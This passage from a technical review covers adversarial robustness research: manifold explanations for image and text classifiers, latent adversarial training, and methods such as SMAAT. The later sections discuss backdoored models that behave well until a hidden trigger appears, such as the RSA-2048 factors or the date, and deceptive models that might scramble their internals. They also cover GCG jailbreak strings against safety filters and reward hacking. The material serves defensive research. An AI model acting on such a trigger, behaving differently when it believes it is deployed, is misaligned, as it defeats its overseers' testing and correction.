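The left side measures how steeply the network's output $N$ changes in directions off the subspace. On the right, $k$ is now the number of hidden neurons active for this input. If half the neurons are active and 90% of directions lead off the subspace, the bound is about 0.47, however long the network trains.

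A steep gradient does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues proved existence separately. Moving in a single direction off the subspace produces an adversarial example for every input, and only the necessary distance varies. This proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most three hidden neurons for images with 784 pixels. They call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and the gradient bound doesn't need it.

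The theory also suggests two remedies that don't use adversarial examples. One is to start training from smaller random weights. The other is L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even those that get no gradient from the data. If each step shrinks weights by 0.1%, the 10 in the worked example falls to about 0.07 after 5,000 steps.

They tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Off-subspace and unrestricted attacks had to move further to succeed, but attacks within the subspace needed almost the same distance as before. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of robustness can change independently. Haldar et al. (2024) similarly proved in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that, in two-layer networks, a larger gap between the intrinsic dimension and the number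 of inputs makes off-manifold attacks easier without affecting accuracy on real data.

Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. On CIFAR10, 216 directions hold 95% of the variance. The other 2,856 hold the remaining 5%, so their weights receive some gradient. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They call high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance ones off-manifold, and assume that the classes overlap only in the high-variance directions.

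Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Beaks distinguish the birds from the insects in those cases. A classifier that has learned to use wing length but not yet beaks can classify every training example correctly with a decision boundary that passes very close to some of them.

For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, they prove that the number of gradient steps needed to learn the low-variance weights grows in proportion to

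$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\parallel}}{\sigma_{\perp}}\right)^{2}$$

where $\sigma_{\parallel}$ and $\sigma_{\perp}$ are the standard deviations in the high-variance and low-variance directions. If one is 100 times the other, learning takes about 10,000 times as many steps. The step size has to be small enough for the high-variance directions, where the loss curves sharply, and this makes progress very slow in the others. When the classes overlap only a little, the loss quickly becomes small and training appears to have finished. Ordinary adversarial training speeds up learning because its perturbations add variance in the low-variance directions.

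Off-manifold inputs here have low variance but distinguish the classes, so the network should rely on them more, and shrinking the off-manifold weights could do harm. In the account by Melamed and colleagues, off-manifold inputs have zero variance and carry no information, so the network should ignore them and shrinking those weights would help.

If slow learning is the problem, longer training should help, and so should second-order optimisers, which take larger steps in directions where the loss curves less. Haldar and colleagues trained networks on unaltered MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images for 1,000 passes through the data. Accuracy under PGD kept rising long after clean accuracy had levelled off. It rose faster with a second-order method, reaching about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR10, 4,000 passes with a standard optimiser gave about 60% at a budget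 of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Their 2026 journal version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, claims that robustness improves significantly without adversarial training.

These numbers are surprisingly high, since normally trained networks usually score about zero. The CIFAR10 figure is well above even the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues got from adversarial training. One possible explanation is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead an attack to them. Very long training pushes the loss close to zero, which can leave PGD with little gradient to follow. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2025) describes networks that withstood even strong gradient-based attacks and attributes this to masking. Attacks that don't use gradients would help show whether masking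 explains these results too.

The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the boundary such networks tend to learn, which keeps a uniform distance from the training examples instead of the largest possible one. But normalisation also limits how large a network's activations can grow, so masking might produce the same pattern. Until someone rules out masking, the theorems about slow learning are more convincing than the robustness figures.

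### What the manifold account leaves unexplained

The manifold account explains well why on-manifold training fails to protect against pixel attacks, and why removing off-manifold sensitivity need not reduce accuracy. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues also use it in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* to explain why adversarial training affects vision and language models differently. The account explains less well why robust image classifiers lose accuracy in practice and need so much data.

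Much of the problem is that robustness generalises poorly from training images to new ones. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network had 93.5% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this gap. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the original network had not reached an unavoidable trade-off between them. The gain was less consistent on CIFAR10, where adding dropout to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

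Stutz and colleagues attribute the need for more data to noise patterns, but Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that requiring robustness rules out the easy way to solve the task. In their example, every coordinate but the last is $+1$ or $-1$, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

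A classifier that uses the last coordinate is perfectly accurate and easy to learn, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero. A classifier that applies the rule instead is perfectly robust, but the learner can only memorise the rule one combination at a time. With 23 coordinates there are about 4.2 million combinations, so a training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them. On average over all possible rules, robust accuracy stays below 51%, barely better than guessing. Robustness and accuracy are fully compatible here and the only obstacle is the amount of data, unlike in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

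Real images are less extreme, but CIFAR10 does have faint directions that predict the label. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. A standard network trained on what remained still reached about 85% accuracy. Training on only the 1,024 directions with the least variance, which hold 0.02% of it, gave 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on only the 16 directions with the most variance, which hold 72% of it, gave just 43%.

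They then kept only those 16 directions and the ones after the first 512. Standard training reached 86% accuracy on these images, while robust training reached 35% robust accuracy. A standard network could use the faint directions, but a robust network could not, and the strong directions did not generalise well enough to replace them.

This complicates the idea that ordinary adversarial training only teaches a network to ignore noise. If directions are off-manifold because the data varies little along them, then some off-manifold directions on CIFAR10 still predict the label, like the $x_2$ that equals 0.05 times the label. A network that learns to ignore them loses information it was using, and it needs more data to learn the same distinctions from stronger features. This can happen even when classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues measured, because their theorem does not limit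 how complicated the robust classifier may be.

It is less certain that more data would remove the drop in accuracy. More data did remove it on FONTS, but Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it once there were enough. If a shortage of data were the only cause, the drop should shrink as the training set grows. It might still shrink with far larger datasets, since normal training may just learn the faint features first.

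The evidence on robust accuracy is clearer. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose design guarantees that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, so they could prove robustness without relying on an attack. On CIFAR10, each doubling of the training set raised this guaranteed robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while extra computation helped much less.

Adding images from a diffusion model brought further improvement. A generator can therefore help with off-manifold robustness by supplying more training images, without restricting the perturbations to the manifold.

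## Does the same pattern appear in text classifiers?

Text classifiers, such as those that sort reviews into positive and negative, show part of the pattern found in image classifiers. Robustness to one kind of text attack often fails to carry over to another. However, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy in image classifiers, while in many text classifiers clean accuracy changes little or even rises. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this difference to the data manifold. Their explanation is the most developed one available and has some support, but the measurements behind it do not test it very directly.

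### What counts as on-manifold text?

Text consists of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "good" and "great". It therefore has no directions to move along, and so no manifold in the mathematical sense. Researchers use "manifold" loosely to mean text that is likely to occur.

Perturbed embeddings rarely match real tokens, but an attack restricted to real tokens can still produce text far from anything a person would write. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{89}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

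How far it strays depends on how it picks replacements. Gradient-guided attacks, such as HotFlip, estimate how much each possible swap would raise the model's loss $L$:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_v$ the embedding of a candidate replacement. The attack evaluates the formula for every token in the vocabulary and tries the most promising ones. The formula doesn't favour words that fit the sentence, so the result often reads as nonsense. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack known for producing jailbreak strings, uses the same idea, as Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

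Other attacks take their candidates from a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanks. The attack hides a word, takes the most probable fillers, and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label. These swaps are much more fluent, but they can still change the correct label. Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" in "The service was excellent" produces an equally fluent sentence with the opposite label. The same problem occurs when a generator of handwritten digits turns a 5 into a convincing 6.

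Attacks on text classifiers therefore usually include a check that the meaning is preserved. TextFooler, for example, substitutes only words whose embeddings are close to the original word's, and rejects a swap if a separate model scores the new sentence as too different from the original. That model only approximates human judgement, like the perceptual distance that researchers use for images.

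### The accuracy puzzle

Embedding-space adversarial training does not require perturbations to correspond to fluent text. Its best-known form is FreeLB, which perturbs a text's embeddings over several gradient steps. Each step also produces a gradient for the model's weights. FreeLB accumulates these gradients and applies them in one update, so the computation used for the attack also trains the model. Researchers mostly applied FreeLB to encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are language models that read a whole text at once and turn it into vectors for a classifier.

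Unlike pixel noise, these perturbations often increased clean accuracy. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on intrinsic dimension, gives a typical example. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by about 8 percentage points but raised it by about 1 on AGNEWS, a set of news articles in four topics. Robustness rose by only about 10 points for text, compared with 40 for images.

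Adversarial training with real-word substitutions can also raise accuracy. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) introduced A2T, a low-compute word-substitution attack meant for use during training. Training BERT and RoBERTa with A2T could improve their accuracy on clean text and on text from other domains, and it gave some protection against other word-substitution attacks. These results resemble what Stutz and colleagues found for on-manifold images, though A2T requires no generator.

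The gains from embedding-space training are modest, however, and don't appear on every dataset. Altinisik and colleagues found that FreeLB++, a later version of FreeLB, raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on AGNEWS and on IMDB film reviews, but lowered it on YELP business reviews by 1.4 points for BERT and 0.9 for RoBERTa. They tested on 1,000 texts from each dataset, so one point is ten texts.

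Their experiments with safety filters, which are small classifiers that flag harmful prompts, provide somewhat better evidence. On one dataset with several thousand test prompts, FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy from 95.4% to 98.6% and RoBERTa's from 94.8% to 98.6%, but lowered DistilBERT's by 0.2 points. So text does seem to differ from images, though more because adversarial training doesn't reduce accuracy much than because it reliably improves it.

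### An explanation from intrinsic dimension

Altinisik and colleagues start from the idea that on-manifold examples improve accuracy while off-manifold ones improve robustness. They argue that the same training procedure produces different proportions of the two in different networks. Each layer of a network has its own manifold, made up of the activations that real data produce there, and perturbations have more room to leave the manifold at some layers than at others.

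To measure this, Altinisik and colleagues approximate each layer's manifold by a flat subspace, as Xiao and colleagues did for images. They collect the activations of the training data, normalise them, and find the $k$ directions in which they vary most. The projection error of an input is the part of its activation that those directions cannot reproduce:

$$e_l^k(x) = h_l(x) - U_l^k (U_l^k)^\top h_l(x)$$

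Here $h_l(x)$ is the normalised activation at layer $l$, and the columns of $U_l^k$ are the $k$ directions. If real activations varied only in the first two of three coordinates, an input with activation $(3, 1, 0.5)$ would have a projection error of $(0, 0, 0.5)$, which has length 0.5. They choose the smallest $k$ that keeps the total error on the data below a threshold $\gamma$. An adversarial example is off-manifold at layer $l$ if the length of its projection error exceeds $\gamma$. To compare layers, they plot the average projection error of the adversarial examples as a proxy for the share that are off-manifold.

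They estimate intrinsic dimension separately, with a method called TwoNN that uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly over a small region of an $I$-dimensional manifold, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows as that distance to the power $I$. It follows that the ratio $\mu$ of the second distance to the first has the probability density

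$$f(\mu \mid I) = I\,\mu^{-(I+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

so the chance that the ratio exceeds some value $t$ is $t^{-I}$. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half the time. In ten dimensions, this happens about once in a thousand cases. TwoNN collects the observed ratios and finds the $I$ that fits them best. Because it looks only at close neighbours, it copes with curved manifolds better than a flat subspace does.

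Altinisik and colleagues then divide the intrinsic dimension by the width of the layer, the number of values in its activation. A small ratio should make adversarial examples more likely to leave the manifold, as Haldar et al. had argued for images. The measurements gave these trends:

| Models | Attack used for projection errors | Intrinsic dimension ÷ width, from first layer to last | Where projection error was highest |
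|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders (BERT, RoBERTa) | TextFooler | Falls | Last layers |
| Image classifiers (ViT, DeiT, VGG-13) | PGD | Rises | Early layers |
| Decoders (Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral) | GCG | Rises | Early layers |

Decoders are the models that generate text one token at a time, as chatbots do.

Adversarial training normally perturbs the first layer. In an image classifier, the first layer has the lowest relative intrinsic dimension, so most perturbations leave the manifold, and the classifier gains robustness but loses accuracy. In BERT, the first layer has a high relative intrinsic dimension, so more of the adversarial examples stay near the manifold. Accuracy then stays about the same or improves, and robustness improves less than in image classifiers.

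### Training at the layer of lowest intrinsic dimension

If this is right, perturbing a later layer of BERT should produce more off-manifold examples and more robustness. Altinisik and colleagues turned the idea into a method called SMAAT (scalable manifold-aware adversarial training). This is latent adversarial training applied to a classifier, with the perturbation added at the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension. For BERT and RoBERTa, the chosen layer was always the last one, so the method works as follows:

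1. Run the text through the network to get a single summary vector, which BERT computes at a marker placed before the first word.
2. Perturb that vector with five steps of PGD to raise the classifier's loss.
3. Train the classification layer that follows to give the correct answer anyway. All the earlier layers keep their original weights.

The attack needs gradients only for the classification layer, so SMAAT takes less GPU time than standard adversarial training. How much less is unclear, because the 2024 version reports 25–33% of the standard GPU time, while the abstract of the published paper reports a reduction of 25–33%.

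Altinisik and colleagues tested it against three word-substitution attacks: TextFooler; PWWS, which uses synonyms; and BERT-Attack, which takes replacement words from a masked language model. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words in a news article and 10% of those in a review, and the altered text had to score above 0.84 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. The results show BERT's clean accuracy, followed by its average accuracy under the three attacks. TMD is a defence that moves activations back towards the manifold when the classifier is in use.

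| Method | AGNEWS | IMDB | YELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.5% / 34.2% | 92.2% / 8.7% | 97.0% / 8.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% / 47.1% | 93.2% / 32.6% | 95.6% / 10.6% |
| TMD | 94.3% / 58.4% | 92.2% / 38.9% | 95.2% / 35.4% |
| SMAAT | 94.6% / 73.5% | 92.2% / 67.4% | 97.0% / 75.9% |

The results for RoBERTa were similar. On YELP, its accuracy under attack rose from 15.7% to 82.6%. SMAAT did not lower either model's clean accuracy by more than half a percentage point on any of the three datasets.

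The predicted division is clearest in document retrieval, where perturbing the last layer worked better against an attack and perturbing the first worked better on ordinary questions. Altinisik and colleagues trained Contriever, an encoder that finds passages relevant to a question, and then planted 50 adversarial passages among the documents. With normal training, 26.1% of questions had no planted passage in the top ten results. FreeLB++, which perturbs the first layer, raised this to 51.7%, and SMAAT, which perturbs the last, raised it to 85.7%. Without the attack, FreeLB++ raised recall in the top ten results from 36.4% to 39.6%, while SMAAT lowered it slightly to 34.9%.

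The choice of layer also mattered, as the explanation predicts. Altinisik and colleagues tried last-layer training on an image classifier and on Llama 2, both of which have their lowest intrinsic dimension near the input. Neither became noticeably more robust than with normal training.

### How well does the explanation hold up?

The projection errors for BERT were measured on TextFooler's adversarial examples, which contain real words, while FreeLB++ trains on perturbed embeddings that usually match no word. So the finding that adversarial examples stay near the manifold in BERT's first layer is being used to explain training with a different kind of perturbation. For image classifiers, both the measurements and the training used PGD. A fair comparison would also measure the projection errors of FreeLB++ perturbations.

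The attacks also differed between model types, which may partly explain the differences in results. This concern is greatest for the decoders, because Altinisik and colleagues estimated their manifold from HelpSteer, a dataset about helpful responses, but took the adversarial examples from a set of harmful requests. Such requests might have been unusual for the model even without the adversarial strings.

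A further complication is that BERT's summary vector, which is computed at a marker, is the same for every text before the first layer and picks up information about the text gradually. An attack can therefore hardly affect it in the first few layers, so we would expect the projection error to grow with depth even if the manifold had nothing to do with it. Altinisik and colleagues use this gradual build-up to explain why the projection error in some image classifiers and decoders peaks slightly after the first layer, but the explanation also applies to BERT.

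They also call manifold approximations based on such flat subspaces "overly simplistic" when explaining why SMAAT does not use one. SMAAT needs only each layer's intrinsic dimension, so a poor approximation does not affect the training. It does affect the evidence that low intrinsic dimension leads to more off-manifold examples, because that evidence compares TwoNN estimates with projection errors from a flat subspace. The two were strongly correlated across layers, but both also change with depth, as do many other properties of a network.

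Another difficulty is that tripling the intrinsic dimension would hardly change how far a typical random perturbation strays from the manifold. BERT's layers are 768 values wide. The component of a random perturbation perpendicular to a flat 10-dimensional manifold would be 99.3% of the perturbation's length, compared with 98.0% for a 30-dimensional one. Adversarial perturbations are not random, so the true difference could be larger, but the ratio of intrinsic dimension to width is not enough to show this.

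The explanation fits the results for clean accuracy least well. If training on off-manifold examples reduces clean accuracy, SMAAT should have reduced it, but BERT's clean accuracy on YELP was exactly the same as with normal training. Altinisik and colleagues also perturbed BERT at eight different depths, from the input to the last layer. Robustness to TextFooler on YELP rose with depth, as predicted, but clean accuracy stayed about the same. If on-manifold examples improved accuracy, we would expect it to be higher when the early layers were perturbed.

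The comparison also includes ASCC and DNE, which keep embedding perturbations close to real words by searching only among mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. A mixture is not a word, but it should be nearer the manifold than an unrestricted perturbation. ASCC nevertheless lowered clean accuracy for both models on all three datasets, by 1.4 to 5.5 points. DNE lowered it for BERT on all three datasets and for RoBERTa on one. Both methods have other components that may have contributed, and A2T could raise accuracy with real word swaps, so restricting perturbations to plausible words might still help, but it clearly isn't enough on its own.

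The worked example with two inputs suggests a simpler reason why SMAAT didn't reduce accuracy. Ignoring the off-manifold direction in that example did no harm because it carried no information about the label, whereas some faint directions in CIFAR10 do. BERT's last layer may be closer to the two-input case, since the earlier layers have already been trained to separate the classes. If so, the accuracy lost to off-manifold training would depend on what the off-manifold directions contain, not only on how many there are.

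A smaller perturbation budget could also explain why text classifiers kept their accuracy under embedding-space training. AdvProp's accuracy gains on images also came with unusually small perturbations. Tamber and colleagues chose their training strengths using a development set of unaltered text, and kept only those that gave a lower loss there than training without attacks. This is sensible practice, but it makes a gain on ordinary text much less surprising. Unless the text and image budgets can be meaningfully compared, it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the manifold rather than to perturbation size.

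### What did SMAAT change?

SMAAT's large gains are also surprising because it changes only the classification layer, so an altered review produces the same summary vector before and after training. If a word swap had moved a positive review's vector into the middle of the negative ones, no new classification layer could have separated them without misclassifying ordinary reviews. The rise from 8.0% to 75.9% on YELP therefore suggests that most swaps had pushed the vector only slightly past a badly placed boundary.

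This would fit the manifold account, but the word-substitution attacks might also have become worse at searching. They find vulnerable words by measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. If the retrained layer is almost 100% confident about every text, the changes become too small to guide the search, and the attack can miss swaps that would fool the classifier. This is the counterpart of gradient masking for attacks that use confidence scores.

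AdvGLUE avoids this problem because its adversarial texts were written in advance, by people and by automated attacks, so no attack has to search during the test. On four of its datasets, Altinisik and colleagues report average accuracies for BERT of 39.5% with normal training, 42.5% with FreeLB++ and 45.1% with SMAAT. For RoBERTa, the averages were 27.5%, 37.1% and 39.6%. SMAAT still did best, but it improved BERT's accuracy over normal training by only 5.6 points, compared with 68 on YELP. The two gains need not match, since the tasks differ and some of the AdvGLUE attacks rewrite whole sentences, but 5.6 points is probably a better guide to how much SMAAT helps BERT against texts it has not seen.

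The safety-filter results need similar caution. Against GCG strings added to harmful prompts from AdvBench, BERT's detection rate was 0% with either normal training or FreeLB++, and 100% with SMAAT. On the much larger HH-RLHF dataset, SMAAT raised RoBERTa's detection rate from 0.3% to 96.8%, but it reached only 51.6% for BERT and 39.5% for DistilBERT, a few points above FreeLB++. The attack ran for 50 rounds of 100 trials. Tamber and colleagues ran theirs for up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates, and warn that smaller attack budgets can make a model seem more robust than it is.

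### Moving activations back to the manifold

Textual manifold-based defence (TMD) applies the manifold idea at test time. As Altinisik and colleagues describe it, TMD trains a generative model on the last-layer activations of ordinary text. It then replaces each new text's activation with a similar one that the generative model can produce, and the classifier uses the replacement. Attacks that work by pushing the activation off the manifold should then fail.

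TMD raised BERT's accuracy under attack on YELP from 8.0% to 35.4% and RoBERTa's from 15.7% to 63.6%, so activations leaving the manifold probably account for a good part of the damage. Clean accuracy on YELP fell by 1.8 points for BERT and 1.3 for RoBERTa, possibly because the generative model reproduces the activations of some ordinary reviews badly. Altinisik and colleagues say TMD does worse than SMAAT because its estimates of the manifold are inaccurate. Some of the remaining errors may instead occur because projection cannot repair an activation that has moved to a region where the manifold belongs to the wrong class.

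Other changes to the activations can help without any reference to a manifold. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, introduced PuRe, which takes the final-layer vectors of a text's tokens and removes the single direction that dominates them:

$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\,v_1^\top$$

Each row of $X$ is one token's vector, and $v_1$ is the dominant direction. With $v_1$ removed, the model trains normally on unaltered text. Across eight datasets, this improved robustness and kept clean accuracy about the same, but removing more directions sharply reduced clean accuracy.

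The manifold account holds that classifiers are vulnerable along directions in which real data hardly vary, whereas PuRe removes the direction in which a text's own vectors are largest. The two findings are compatible, because a direction can dominate within one text and still vary little between texts. But this difference makes a gain in robustness from altering the last layer weak evidence about which directions caused the problem.

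### Transfer between kinds of text attack

Robustness mostly failed to transfer between pixel and on-manifold attacks on images. Tamber and colleagues tested whether it transfers between kinds of text attack. They used retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query, and reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's responses. These models are convenient to test because failure is easy to define. For example, an attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ends up ranked above a relevant one.

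One study compared attacks that used simple typos and word deletions, gradient-guided swaps, and swaps proposed by a masked language model. It also tested inserting whole sentences from Wikipedia and other sources, which should not make a passage more relevant. The study trained models on perturbed embeddings, typos, gradient-guided swaps, inserted text or paraphrases. Each training method could improve performance on ordinary data, but training with one method often failed to protect against other attacks. In particular, training on token swaps or perturbed embeddings did not protect well against inserted text.

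This is similar to the gap between pixel attacks and on-manifold attacks. An inserted sentence is normal, fluent language, so learning to resist unreadable swaps or embedding noise teaches a model little about how to treat it. The analogy is imperfect, because a fluent sentence in the wrong place makes the whole passage rather unlikely.

Of the methods in these experiments, training on paraphrases comes closest to training on the manifold, since a good paraphrase is fluent and keeps the original meaning. It gave only limited robustness, and Tamber and colleagues left it out of their combined method. However, they did not search for paraphrases that the model would score badly. In images, random changes along the manifold also improved accuracy much less than adversarial ones, so the result does not rule out a benefit from adversarially chosen paraphrases.

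Training on a combination of perturbed embeddings, typos, gradient-guided swaps and inserted text could make a text classifier more robust than any single method, even against the attack that method was designed for. On images, combined training had usually given slightly less robustness than the specialised methods. One possible reason is that the text attacks overlap more, since typos and gradient-guided swaps both exploit a model's sensitivity to individual tokens.

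Reward models also provide a test closer to actual use. A chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model tends to find responses that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. Nobody specifies these responses in advance. Tamber and colleagues found that reward models trained with the combined method led to less reward hacking and better-aligned chatbots. This kind of transfer matters most for safety, and it came from covering several kinds of perturbation, most of which produce text that no person would write.

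## What does latent adversarial training perturb, and what did it improve?

SMAAT perturbed activations to protect text classifiers against word swaps, which anyone can find by trying enough words. AI safety researchers wanted to use latent adversarial training (LAT) on a harder problem, removing failures that nobody can trigger during training because nobody knows or can construct the input that would cause them.

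### From impossible inputs to internal states

Casper and colleagues credit earlier online posts on the idea by the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano (*Worst-case guarantees*, 2019), Evan Hubinger (2019) and Adam Jermyn (2022). All three worried that a model might behave well on everything its developers try and then do something catastrophic in use.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) repeats an example of Christiano's. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody had found. Imagine a model that behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check for them with a single multiplication, but an adversary searching for bad inputs would have to factor the number. Adversarial training would therefore never encounter the failure, which would appear only if someone later published the factors. A more ordinary trigger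 could be the date, because it helps a model distinguish training from use.

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing a complete one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description.

For this to work, the adversary must be able to find a damaging description whenever one exists, and the model must be able to behave acceptably under every description allowed. Allowing more descriptions makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder. If the adversary may submit "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", it always succeeds, and the model has nothing useful to learn.

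Hubinger suggested weighting each description by how likely it is to come true. If $A$ is the event that an input encountered in use fits the description, then

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \;\ge\; \Pr[A]\cdot\Pr[\text{failure}\mid A]$$

Hubinger uses the largest such product as an estimate of the total risk. This is a soft version of a manifold restriction, because it doesn't exclude unlikely inputs but gives them little weight, however badly the model would behave on them. The method requires estimating both probabilities for inputs that nobody can construct, and Hubinger concludes that this would take much better tools for understanding what happens inside a model.

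*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed searching the model's activations instead. An adversary, the Surgeon, alters the activations of the model being trained, the Agent, which learns to behave well despite the changes. In the RSA-2048 example, the Agent's activations must somehow represent that the factors have appeared. The Surgeon can create that representation without knowing the factors.

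An unrestricted Surgeon would always win too. If the aim is a language model that never writes "kill", the Surgeon can raise that word's score in the final layer, when the Agent can no longer prevent it. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, limiting it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

One reader objected in a comment that the cap could make the switch unreachable. Suppose the switch is a single neuron that has the value 0 when off and 5 when on. If the Surgeon may change each neuron by at most 0.5, it cannot turn the switch on directly. It would have to make many small changes in earlier layers, and finding the right ones might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could apply all of it to one neuron.

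Other readers worried that training might teach a model to scramble its internals rather than behave better. Jermyn agreed that this could happen, and expected LAT to fail against a model that was already robustly deceptive. On this view, LAT has to start early, while any switch is still simple enough to find.

### The training procedure

Casper and colleagues turned the idea into an experiment on existing networks. With the network split into a first part $f$ and a second part $g$, training repeats these steps:

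1. Run a batch of inputs through $f$ to get their activations.
2. Use PGD to search for a perturbation $\delta$ of each input's activations that raises the loss as much as possible within a norm budget.
3. Clip the perturbed activations to the range found in the unperturbed batch.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss that $g$ gives on the perturbed activations.

Apart from the clipping, the objective is

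$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of $f$ and $g$. The objective differs from that of ordinary adversarial training only in where $\delta_i$ enters. The method has no counterpart to Jermyn's limit on how many activations may change.

The search is also untargeted, meaning it makes the correct answer less likely without aiming at a particular wrong one. Casper and colleagues left targeted attacks to later work, such as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2025).

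Researchers had already perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers, mainly to defend against small pixel changes with less computation. Casper and colleagues expected this method to help against unforeseen failures too. They reasoned that later layers represent inputs more compactly and abstractly, so a small change there might trigger a failure that would otherwise require a very unusual input.

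### Why include activations that no input produces?

The advantage that Casper and colleagues see in searching beyond reachable activations is easiest to understand with an unknown trigger input $x'$ that has the same correct answer $y$ as a training input $x$. If the activations of $x'$ lie within the budget around those of $x$, then

$$L\big(g(f(x')),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)$$

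because $f(x')-f(x)$ is one of the perturbations on the right. If training makes the right side small, the model also gets $x'$ right, although nobody ever constructed it. The unreachable activations inside the budget do no harm to this argument. They only make the task harder for the model.

The argument is weakest on the distance between $f(x')$ and $f(x)$, because nobody can measure it for an unknown trigger. Researchers who plant a trojan themselves could measure it by running the same input with and without the trigger. The argument also requires PGD to find the worst perturbation or one close to it, and the clipping to allow the activations of $x'$.

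The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* compares attacks on activations and weights with safety factors in construction. Engineers may design a building to hold five times the greatest load they expect, and a model that withstands perturbations harsher than any input could cause might have a similar margin. But the building's extra load is the same kind of load it bears in normal use, while a perturbation that no input can produce may affect a network in ways that inputs never do. Resistance to it could therefore be weak evidence of robustness to the perturbations that do occur.

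### What the clipping restricts

Casper and colleagues clip activations to reduce the risk that the attack moves them to an irrelevant part of the latent space. The limits are the minimum and maximum of the unperturbed activations "across all neurons in the current batch". If this is meant literally, every neuron in the layer has the same limits. The attack could then push a neuron that normally stays between 0 and 1 up to 20, if another neuron reaches 20 and the norm budget allows it.

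Separate limits for each neuron would be stricter but would still miss most departures from the manifold. Suppose two neurons always have equal values, which range from −1 to 1, so the manifold is a diagonal line. An attack can move the activations from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), which is off the line. Clipping each neuron to its own range would leave this point unchanged, because both values are still between −1 and 1.

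Clipping each neuron to its own limits would work perfectly if the second neuron were always 0, as the second input was in the earlier worked example, because clipping would reset it to 0. Such clipping can therefore remove a perturbation in an off-manifold direction that lines up with a single neuron, but it often fails to remove one in a direction that combines several. It also has little effect on small perturbations, since most activations start well inside their limits.

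Stricter clipping could defeat the purpose of LAT, however. A trojan's switch stays off throughout a clean batch, so if the switch is a single neuron, separate limits for each neuron would prevent LAT from ever turning it on. The trigger does produce the "on" activation, but that activation lies outside the range of the training data. A restriction that treats the training activations as the whole manifold would therefore exclude exactly the failures that Jermyn wanted to find. One range shared by all neurons might let the attack turn the switch on, but only because it is so loose.

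Casper and colleagues also tried scaling each neuron's perturbation by the standard deviation of that neuron's activations in the batch, which makes the attack change neurons more if their activations vary more. They set a minimum scale so that the attack could still change every neuron. The scaling made no clear difference to the results. Like clipping, it ignores how neurons vary together, so the result is weak evidence about whether a better approximation of the manifold would help.

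### How the experiments measured improvement

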